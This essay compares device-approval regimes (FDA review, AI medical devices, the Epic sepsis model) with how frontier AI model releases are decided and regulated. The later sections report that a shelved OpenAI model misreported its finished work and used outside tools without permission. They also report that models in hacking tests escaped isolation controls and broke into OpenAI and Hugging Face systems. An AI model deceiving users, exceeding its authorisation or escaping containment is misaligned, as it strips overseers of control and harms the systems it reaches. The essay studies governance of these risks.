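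These figures are shares of recalls, not recall rates. If 95 per cent of devices came through 510(k) but accounted for 71 per cent of recalls, each would be less likely to be recalled than a device from another route. In 2021, Jonathan Dubin and colleagues compared recall rates for about 28,000 devices cleared through 510(k) and about 300 with premarket approval. Those with premarket approval were about 2.7 times as likely to be recalled.

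Stricter review may not be the reason PMA devices were recalled more often. They include implants that keep people alive, so small faults matter more, and manufacturers and doctors watch for them more closely. A fair comparison needs similar devices that took different routes. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* comes closer by looking only at knee implants from 2007 to 2017, and found that recall rates depended on the route. Even then, the FDA may have sent the more unusual knee implants through the stricter route.

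The hip implants and Menaflex are better evidence against 510(k) than the recall totals, because in both cases we can identify a specific question that the process didn't require anyone to answer.

### The evidence behind AI devices

Nearly all AI devices also come through 510(k). AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of 1,430 had done so by the end of 2025. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the FDA's public list had 1,614 entries by 5 September 2026, of which 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The FDA cautions that the list is incomplete.

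In 2025, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the FDA's published summaries for 691 such devices. Only 53 per cent of the summaries described a study, and six of those studies were randomised trials. Fewer than half gave a sample size, and the median was 300. Thirty-one summaries, or 4.5 per cent, reported the participants' demographic characteristics. A hospital that serves mostly older black patients could not tell from the other 660 whether the device had been tested on similar people.

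*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is both the title and the main finding of a 2026 paper. Most of these devices analyse medical images. A trial of patient outcomes would be excessive for software that only measures kidney volume, because stored scans can show whether the measurement is right. But for software that moves some patients up a queue or suggests a diagnosis, accuracy on stored scans doesn't show that anyone gets better treatment.

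Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined whether a lack of clinical evidence predicts recalls. They followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 43 had been recalled, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
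|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled, but much of this gap may have other causes. Software built into equipment had a recall rate of 12.1 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for standalone software. When Ren and colleagues took such characteristics into account, they estimated that a typical device with no reported problems had a 4.9 per cent chance of recall in its first year if it had no study and a 3.7 per cent chance if it had one. The uncertainty ranges, roughly 2 to 17 per cent and 1 to 13 per cent, overlap so much that there may be no difference.

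Recalls are also a poor measure of whether AI works. If software misses one tumour in five, hospitals may not notice, and then nobody will recall it. Among the 43 recalled devices, the most commonly reported problems were with how people used them, affecting 12 devices, and this may be the more useful finding. A regulator reviewing software before sale can't see much of how people will use it.

### Approving updates before they exist

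A manufacturer that retrains its AI normally needs a new FDA review for any significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve specified future changes along with the original device. The plan describes each kind of change, how the manufacturer will test it, what result the test must show and what could go wrong. If an update stays within the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission.

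Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new X-ray machines, provided that each version finds at least 90 of 100 collapsed lungs in a test set that the developers cannot see. The plan would not cover using the software on children, because that would be a new use.

The FDA has to examine such a plan carefully, because the company itself will judge whether each new version passes. If the pass mark is 90 per cent and the test has only 100 cases, a version that really finds 85 per cent of collapsed lungs has about a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the company gets another chance with every version it tries. With 1,000 cases, that version's chance of passing would be close to zero. The plan should therefore fix the size of the test and limit the number of attempts.

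The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, and about 10 per cent of new AI clearances in 2025 included one, according to IntuitionLabs. A plan applies only to the first gate, the FDA's review, so a hospital that tested last year's version still needs to hear about each update and may need to test again.

These plans suit software with a narrow task and errors that can be counted. Generative AI is harder to plan for because it can answer questions that nobody thought to test. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risk of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

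### Software that needs no review

Some medical software never reaches the FDA. In 2016 Congress exempted administrative software, such as billing tools, along with some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, decision-support software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines.
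- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA loosened its interpretation, saying it would generally not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

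The fourth condition matters most. A doctor choosing a blood pressure drug can read the guideline that the software cites, but a nurse who gets an alert about a deteriorating patient may have two minutes and no practical way to check a score built from dozens of measurements. If software is exempt on the assumption that clinicians will check it, the hospital has to make sure they have the time and information to do so.

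### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although it had not gone through any of the FDA's review routes. Epic reported good results in its own documents, and the model came with software that the hospitals already used.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results in 2021. It had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, while Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

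The model's sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis whom it flagged, was 33 per cent at the alert threshold the researchers tested. For every 1,000 hospital stays, the results work out roughly as follows:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 |

Staff would have had to respond to about eight of the model's alerts to find one patient with sepsis, and would still have missed two thirds of the cases. Many of the patients the model found were already getting treatment. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly.

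Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model first, as a hospital should before using it. That may be true, but it supports the case for a proper second gate, since a hospital that used the model without tuning it would not have known how well it worked there.

In a 2024 Michigan study, Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues found that the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time if they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62 per cent when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have been partly detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis, which helps to explain how the 87 per cent figure could be correct but of little use to a doctor who wants a warning.

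The 2021 results are for an older version of the model, which Epic changed in 2022, including its definition of sepsis. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before use. In 2024 the FDA authorised a different company's sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route. Since 2025 a federal rule has required suppliers of certified record systems to tell hospitals how they developed and tested predictive tools, although in December 2025 the government proposed dropping that requirement.

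### Who tests AI in a hospital, and who decides

Local testing has become more common. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, 65 per cent of which used AI or other predictive models. Of the hospitals using models, 61 per cent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44 per cent had checked for bias. In the federal government's analysis of the 2024 survey, 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI, and about four in five of these reported evaluating it for accuracy.

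These surveys rely on hospitals' own accounts of their practice, and "evaluating" can mean anything from a six-month trial to a few hours of work in a spreadsheet. Nong and colleagues also found that richer hospitals were more likely to test. Patients at poorer hospitals may therefore be less protected against faults in the same software, even though those hospitals may differ most from the places where its developers tested it.

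About two thirds of hospitals in the 2024 survey made a committee or task force responsible for evaluating AI, and many also named department heads or other staff. American hospitals have no general equivalent of England's clinical safety standards, which require the deploying organisation to sign off on its own use of a system. A committee can bring together a doctor, a nurse, a statistician and someone who knows the software, but one named person still needs the power to switch a model off.

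A short trial can be enough to reveal a large fault. Suppose a small hospital has 4,000 stays a year and 7 per cent of the patients develop sepsis, or about 23 a month. The supplier says its alert catches two thirds of them, or about 15. If it really catches one third, the chance of it catching 15 or more in a month is less than 1 in 500. A month-long silent trial, followed by a careful review of the patients' records, would therefore probably expose a failure as bad as the one in Michigan.

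A hospital could not tell from a month of results that the alert catches 60 per cent of cases instead of 67, or that it works badly for a group with only two cases. Small hospitals could pool their results to look for such problems, although a shared average can hide one hospital where the alert fails.

### What delay costs

Companies and many doctors worry that gates keep useful devices from patients. In Europe, IPN reports that 60 per cent of notified bodies take 13 to 18 months to certify a quality system and product together, and 29 per cent take 19 to 24 months. RAPS cites a study for the European Commission in which more than half of device companies said they had cut their product ranges to cope with the newer regulations. Some of the dropped products were probably obsolete or little used, but others may have been important to a few patients, such as children who need unusually small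 heart catheters, which earn companies little.

On average, the application is with the manufacturer for 58 per cent of the certification time, so an 18-month certification would still take more than ten months if the notified body did its share instantly. Clearer instructions about what to submit might therefore save as much time as faster reviews.

Sometimes there is good evidence of what patients lose when deployment is delayed. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. If a country that screens a million women a year got the same results, a year's delay would leave about 1,400 cancers undetected at that year's screening. Some of those women would be harmed, though not all, because some of the cancers would grow slowly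 or turn up later.

The trial also shows that developers can test AI on a very large scale before everyone adopts it. Approving mammography software based on that trial is much safer than approving a different product based on its similarity to the one tested.

The acceptable delay depends on what treatment patients can get in the meantime. Conventional hip replacements already worked well when metal-on-metal hips arrived, so patients would have lost little by waiting for better evidence. Suppose 2 per cent of conventional hips need repair within two years and the new design fails four times as often. A launch limited to 500 patients in a registry would produce about 40 repairs where doctors expected 10, and the manufacturer could stop before thousands more people received the implant. If a child has no alternative to a new catheter, a regulator can reasonably accept much weaker evidence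 before the first use, as long as someone records what happens to each child.

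## Who can stop the release of a frontier AI model

No American or European authority has to agree before a company releases a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to the public. The decision is mostly the company's own, with its staff testing the model and its executives judging the results. By contrast, a company that wants to sell a new heart valve in the United States must first persuade the FDA that the valve is safe and effective.

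The evidence is also weaker than for a level crossing. A frontier model has no single intended use, so nobody can write a complete specification for it, let alone prove that it meets one. Developers instead test the model, look for ways to make it misbehave, and add filters and monitoring. Even a very large set of tests covers only a tiny share of what people will ask the model to do.

### What a release leaves to the businesses that build on the model

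Approving a model for public release doesn't settle whether it is good enough for a particular job. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The harms it covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

Suppose the emergency-call AI runs on an OpenAI model. Engineers expect six deaths over ten years across the 30 control rooms. Because the deaths would happen one at a time, a review of this kind would probably never look for them. The seller and the ambulance service still have to do their own tests.

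Businesses also inherit any general faults that the developer's tests missed. If a model does something unauthorised in one task out of 5,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has an 82 per cent chance of missing it. A business that runs 2,000 tasks a day would have such an incident every two or three days on average. The business can limit the damage by restricting which tools the model can use and having a person approve payments, but it can't retrain the model.

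### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, staff run the tests, and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, top leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards up to and including halting a release, under commitments the company made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The Associated Press reported the following month that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever done so.

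The arrangements at OpenAI may be changing. In May 2026, the company called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It had also dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the team's duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports. Those groups may do the work just as well, but outsiders now have more trouble finding out who is responsible for it.

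At Anthropic, staff specialists draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), they afterwards send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors.

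Google DeepMind is the least specific of the three about who makes the decision. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case for a model that reaches a critical capability level, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. An earlier version gave examples of such bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council, but did not identify one person or council that always decides.

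| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the assessment | Staff | Staff specialists | Staff |
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No separate body, though staff comment on the draft | No body named |
| Decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Can reverse the decision | Board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Board, through its ordinary powers; board and Trust must approve in one special case | No procedure published |
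| What outsiders see | System card for each major model | System cards, and a Risk Report every three to six months with some redactions | Model cards and safety reports |

None of the three gives a formal vote to customers or to members of the public who could be harmed. The Trust comes closest, because Anthropic set it up to consider the interests of humanity as well as those of shareholders, but the public doesn't choose its members.

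### What Anthropic's Trust can do

Since 29 April 2026, under version 3.2 of the policy, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026).

These powers help the Trust find out whether Anthropic's assessment is sound, but the review comes too late to stop a release. Reviewers get the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have made their decision, so a damning review could appear five weeks after a model went on sale. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews earlier in future.

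If the Trust doesn't ask for a full review, Anthropic has to commission one only when two conditions hold: the model can automate the company's AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress, and the public version of the report leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk.

The board and the Trust do have a veto in one situation. Both must approve the Risk Report if a "marginal risk" argument, that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Suppose five companies sell models that could help someone build a weapon, and together these models create a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year. If an attacker can easily switch between models, withdrawing one leaves the chance close to 1 per cent. Each company can then truthfully say that its own model adds little risk, and all five can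 keep selling their models.

It makes sense to require more approvals for such a dangerous argument. But someone has to decide whether the argument played a "major" role, and the policy puts the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of questions of interpretation. The officer is one of the two people whose decision would need approval, and can therefore judge whether it does. Anthropic could easily fix this by letting the Trust decide when the special procedure applies.

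### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development or deployment if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic dropped this in version 3.0 of the policy, arguing that if it paused while less careful companies kept going, those companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

Williams and Freund give a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because it would then have to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. They also point out that the old promise had an escape clause for cases where competitors did not take similar precautions.

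Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report admitting high risk would provoke a much weaker reaction than a broken promise. They still prefer the new version on balance, since they doubted that Anthropic would have paused anyway. They suggest requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability, which would take little effort and add a second decision before release.

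Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions. If it has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. These promises avoid the problem of one company stopping alone. But to apply them, Anthropic would need to know what its rivals are doing, and it concedes that it often will not.

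The company can also change the policy, with the board's approval and after consulting the Trust. It published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The latest lets Anthropic restrict the fully unredacted Risk Report to about 200 employees; previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the whole arrangement rests on trust. That is fair, though outsiders can at least see from the published record of changes when Anthropic has loosened a rule.

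### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers at the company had raised concerns during internal testing.

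Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas:

- Deception. The model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done.
- "Scope authorization". It pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

Jain told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI has not disclosed who decided that. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against release and the leadership may have agreed, or the product team may have withdrawn the model before the group made a recommendation. OpenAI also has not disclosed whether the board's committee took part, whether anyone argued for release, or what score would have been good enough.

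It is also unclear whether any written rule required the decision. The Preparedness Framework deals mainly with capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than with faults such as lying about a finished task. The newer governance framework includes deception under "loss of control", but OpenAI calls most of those risk levels exploratory. If the decision was discretionary, OpenAI could decide differently about the next model without breaking any rule.

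OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is still the best public evidence that a frontier company can refuse to release its own product. OpenAI gave up a more capable model days or weeks before launch, and it evidently listened to staff who found problems. But the decision was fairly easy commercially. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work or opens accounts without asking, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it already had a strong model on sale. A harder test would be a model that customers love and that endangers only other people.

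The comparison with a predecessor also has a weakness, because a model slightly more honest than a dishonest predecessor would pass. OpenAI may also have fixed limits, but outsiders can't tell unless it publishes them.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, its *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter safety requirements were slowing the company's releases.

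### Danger before release

A release gate can't prevent harm that a model causes during internal testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company that nobody had told them to attack.

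On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for hacking. The Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards during development for a model at that level, whether or not the company plans to sell it. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models, which Constantin says added about 20 per cent to computing costs. GPT-6 Astra, apparently the same model, went on sale a few weeks later.

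Releasing the model may have been reasonable, because the framework allows release once safeguards have reduced the risk enough. But OpenAI itself judged whether its safeguards were sufficient, while it was rewriting the framework.

Some companies have started to put gates earlier than release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Anthropic's Risk Reports also cover some models that only its own staff use. Both steps make sense because an employee can give an unreleased model access to valuable systems that no customer could reach.

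### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given access similar to that of its employees to six staff of METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

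OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The company has also set rules on disputes, conflicts of interest, and conversations between assessors and employees.

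In one respect, the comparison with bank examination makes these arrangements look stronger than they are. A bank examiner reports to a regulator that can fine the bank, restrict its business or close it, whereas METR reports to the company and the public, and neither METR nor the public can order the company to stop a release.

Publishing their findings still gives evaluators some influence, particularly if they can publish before release, but a delay can remove most of it. If an evaluator needed a month to write a report and the developer then asked for another 30 days, the report would appear two months after the tests, when the developer might already be replacing the model. Evaluators could protect themselves by agreeing with the developer in advance that they may publish one sentence at any time on whether they object to a release, even if the details have to wait.

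Because METR assesses both companies, its staff can compare them. But any mistake in its methods could affect the assessments of two of the leading developers at once.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on employees who will talk to them, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers five weeks before it announced its programme. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

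OpenAI said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust", and that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

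Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company has legitimate secrets, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But whichever account is right, staff who don't know where the limits are may stay quiet even when the rules would let them speak. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing the rules on what employees may tell an embedded assessor, and by letting someone other than their managers judge alleged breaches.

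California law protects certain AI safety employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Its list of recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR. Legislators who want to rely on these evaluators could add them.

### The White House Accord

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

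The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. This may not matter much, since an auditor can start by learning how a company works. The more serious weaknesses are that the commitments are voluntary and neither deadline has a stated penalty. An auditor can report that a company lacks a control, but the accord gives nobody the job of blocking the release of the company's next model until that control is in place.

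The accord could still matter if it makes auditing normal. An insurer or a large customer might refuse to deal with a company that failed its audit, and Congress could later turn the standards into law.

### What the law requires

Williams and Freund observe that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for frontier AI law in California, New York and the European Union. The laws mostly require each company to have a process and to disclose parts of it:

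| Law | Main duties for frontier developers | Penalties and other powers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Set criteria for acceptable risk, assess the model against them, send the EU's AI Office a report by the time of release, report serious incidents | Fines up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; power to restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Fines up to $1 million per violation |
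| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Fines up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The EU's code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties under the AI Act. A signatory may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable, using criteria it writes and applies itself. Companies also make the judgement themselves for most high-risk systems under the Act. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks in Europe, but the company's framework does not describe any power to keep a model out of the European market.

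Under SB 53, a company likewise chooses its own rules and can be fined for breaking them, but it may change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For the smallest of these, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in voluntary policies that the law doesn't enforce. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy SB 53 and the EU code, and described its Preparedness Framework as going beyond those requirements in places. Anthropic also has a compliance document separate from its voluntary policy. If either company broke a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, it might face embarrassment but no fine under SB 53.

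New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

### Can any public body block a release?

In the United States, no regulator has to approve a frontier model before release. A court could order a company to withdraw one, but someone would first have to show that the company had broken a law or was causing a legally recognised harm.

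The European Commission can go further. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by evaluating a model and requiring the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. However, the developer does not need the Commission's approval before release. The AI Office may receive the developer's report only on the day of release, too late to check it beforehand. If people can download the model, a later recall cannot retrieve their copies.

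General laws sometimes work faster than laws written for AI. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The authority was concerned with privacy and protecting children, not catastrophic risk, and its order applied only in Italy.

China comes closest to requiring government approval before a model is released. Since 2023 it has required companies to complete a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. The rules focus heavily on content, including political content, so approval is poor evidence that a model could not help someone build a weapon. But Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models under this system, which shows that a government can make a fast-moving industry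 wait for permission.

### Scoring the companies' frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice on each criterion from the other eleven could reach 52 per cent.

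The last figure is the most useful. It covers practices that at least one company already follows, so no company can easily claim they are impossible. Even a company that adopted all of them would miss almost half of what the raters wanted. Nearly all the companies failed to set a numerical limit on risk or to specify when they would stop development.

These scores measure companies' documents rather than their behaviour. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra would not have raised its score, and a company could score well on a framework that its executives ignore. The raters also chose and weighted the criteria, so small differences between companies mean little. The scores date from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

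The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing but urges the company to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The index also praises Anthropic's evaluations and transparency, and recommends that the company restore its promise to pause and replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

OpenAI would have a real internal veto if an advisory group could overrule the leadership. But the group consists of OpenAI leaders, and the chief executive might choose its members with that power in mind. It would be safer to send every disagreement between the two to the board's committee before release, with both sides' reasons in writing.

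### Company discretion or an outside veto

Companies have a good case for keeping the decision, starting with speed. Leading developers produce a new model about every two months. If they had to wait the 13 to 18 months that a European medical device certificate usually takes, six to nine more models would be ready before the first was approved. Some of those models might help find new drugs or repair insecure software, so delaying them could also harm people.

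Companies also know more about their models than anyone else, and the tests for them change quickly. Anthropic explains in its policy's changelog that its best tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance. If a company's own board can't keep up with the tests, a government office would have even more trouble.

OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. A regulator that had to set a pass mark based on such uncertain science might block safe models and approve dangerous ones. And if only one country had a veto, developers elsewhere could take the lead.

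Uncertainty about what a model can do is also a reason not to leave the release decision to the company that built it. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold in AI research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Who makes the assessment matters more when it depends on judgement, because someone who gains from approval is more likely to interpret the evidence in favour of release. The people who would suffer from a mistake also never agreed to let the company make that judgement for them.

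A veto that applied to every leading developer would also solve the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise, because a company could stop without falling behind if its competitors had to stop for the same reason. Anthropic recommends that third parties determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. OpenAI wants Congress to mandate safety requirements based on capability. Both companies therefore accept outside rules in principle, although obeying an order to withdraw a model is much harder than supporting a law in general.

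The knowledge problem has also become less serious, because METR's staff now work inside two of the companies. A regulator could rely on embedded evaluators or licensed verification organizations for the technical work, much as the FAA relies on Boeing's staff, as long as it made the decision itself and had enough experts to question their findings.

Suppose a regulator reviewed 20 frontier releases a year and delayed each by a month. If one release in 2,000 had a flaw that would kill 10,000 people, and the review caught half of these flaws, it would save on average

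20 × 1/2,000 × 1/2 × 10,000 = 50 lives a year

or 2.5 lives per release. The review would be worthwhile if a month's delay cost fewer lives than that. If only one release in 200,000 had such a flaw, the benefit would fall to 0.025 lives per release, and even a small cost from delay would outweigh it. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The second would be hard to defend, though, for a model whose own developer cannot rule out that it has crossed a danger threshold.

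This favours a narrow veto over a general licence. A public body could review only models that reach a serious danger threshold, or whose developer cannot show that they fall below it. It could block a release on stated grounds, such as safeguards that its testers repeatedly defeated. If it did not object within 30 days, the release would go ahead. The review should also cover extensive use inside the company, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

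A narrow veto would have applied to GPT-6 Astra, where OpenAI had evidence that the model might have a Critical hacking ability and judged its own safeguards. It would still have let OpenAI decide for itself about GPT-6.1 Astra, which misreports finished work. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. If Congress creates one without the power to block a release, its staff could find that a model's safeguards don't work and be unable to stop the company from releasing it.
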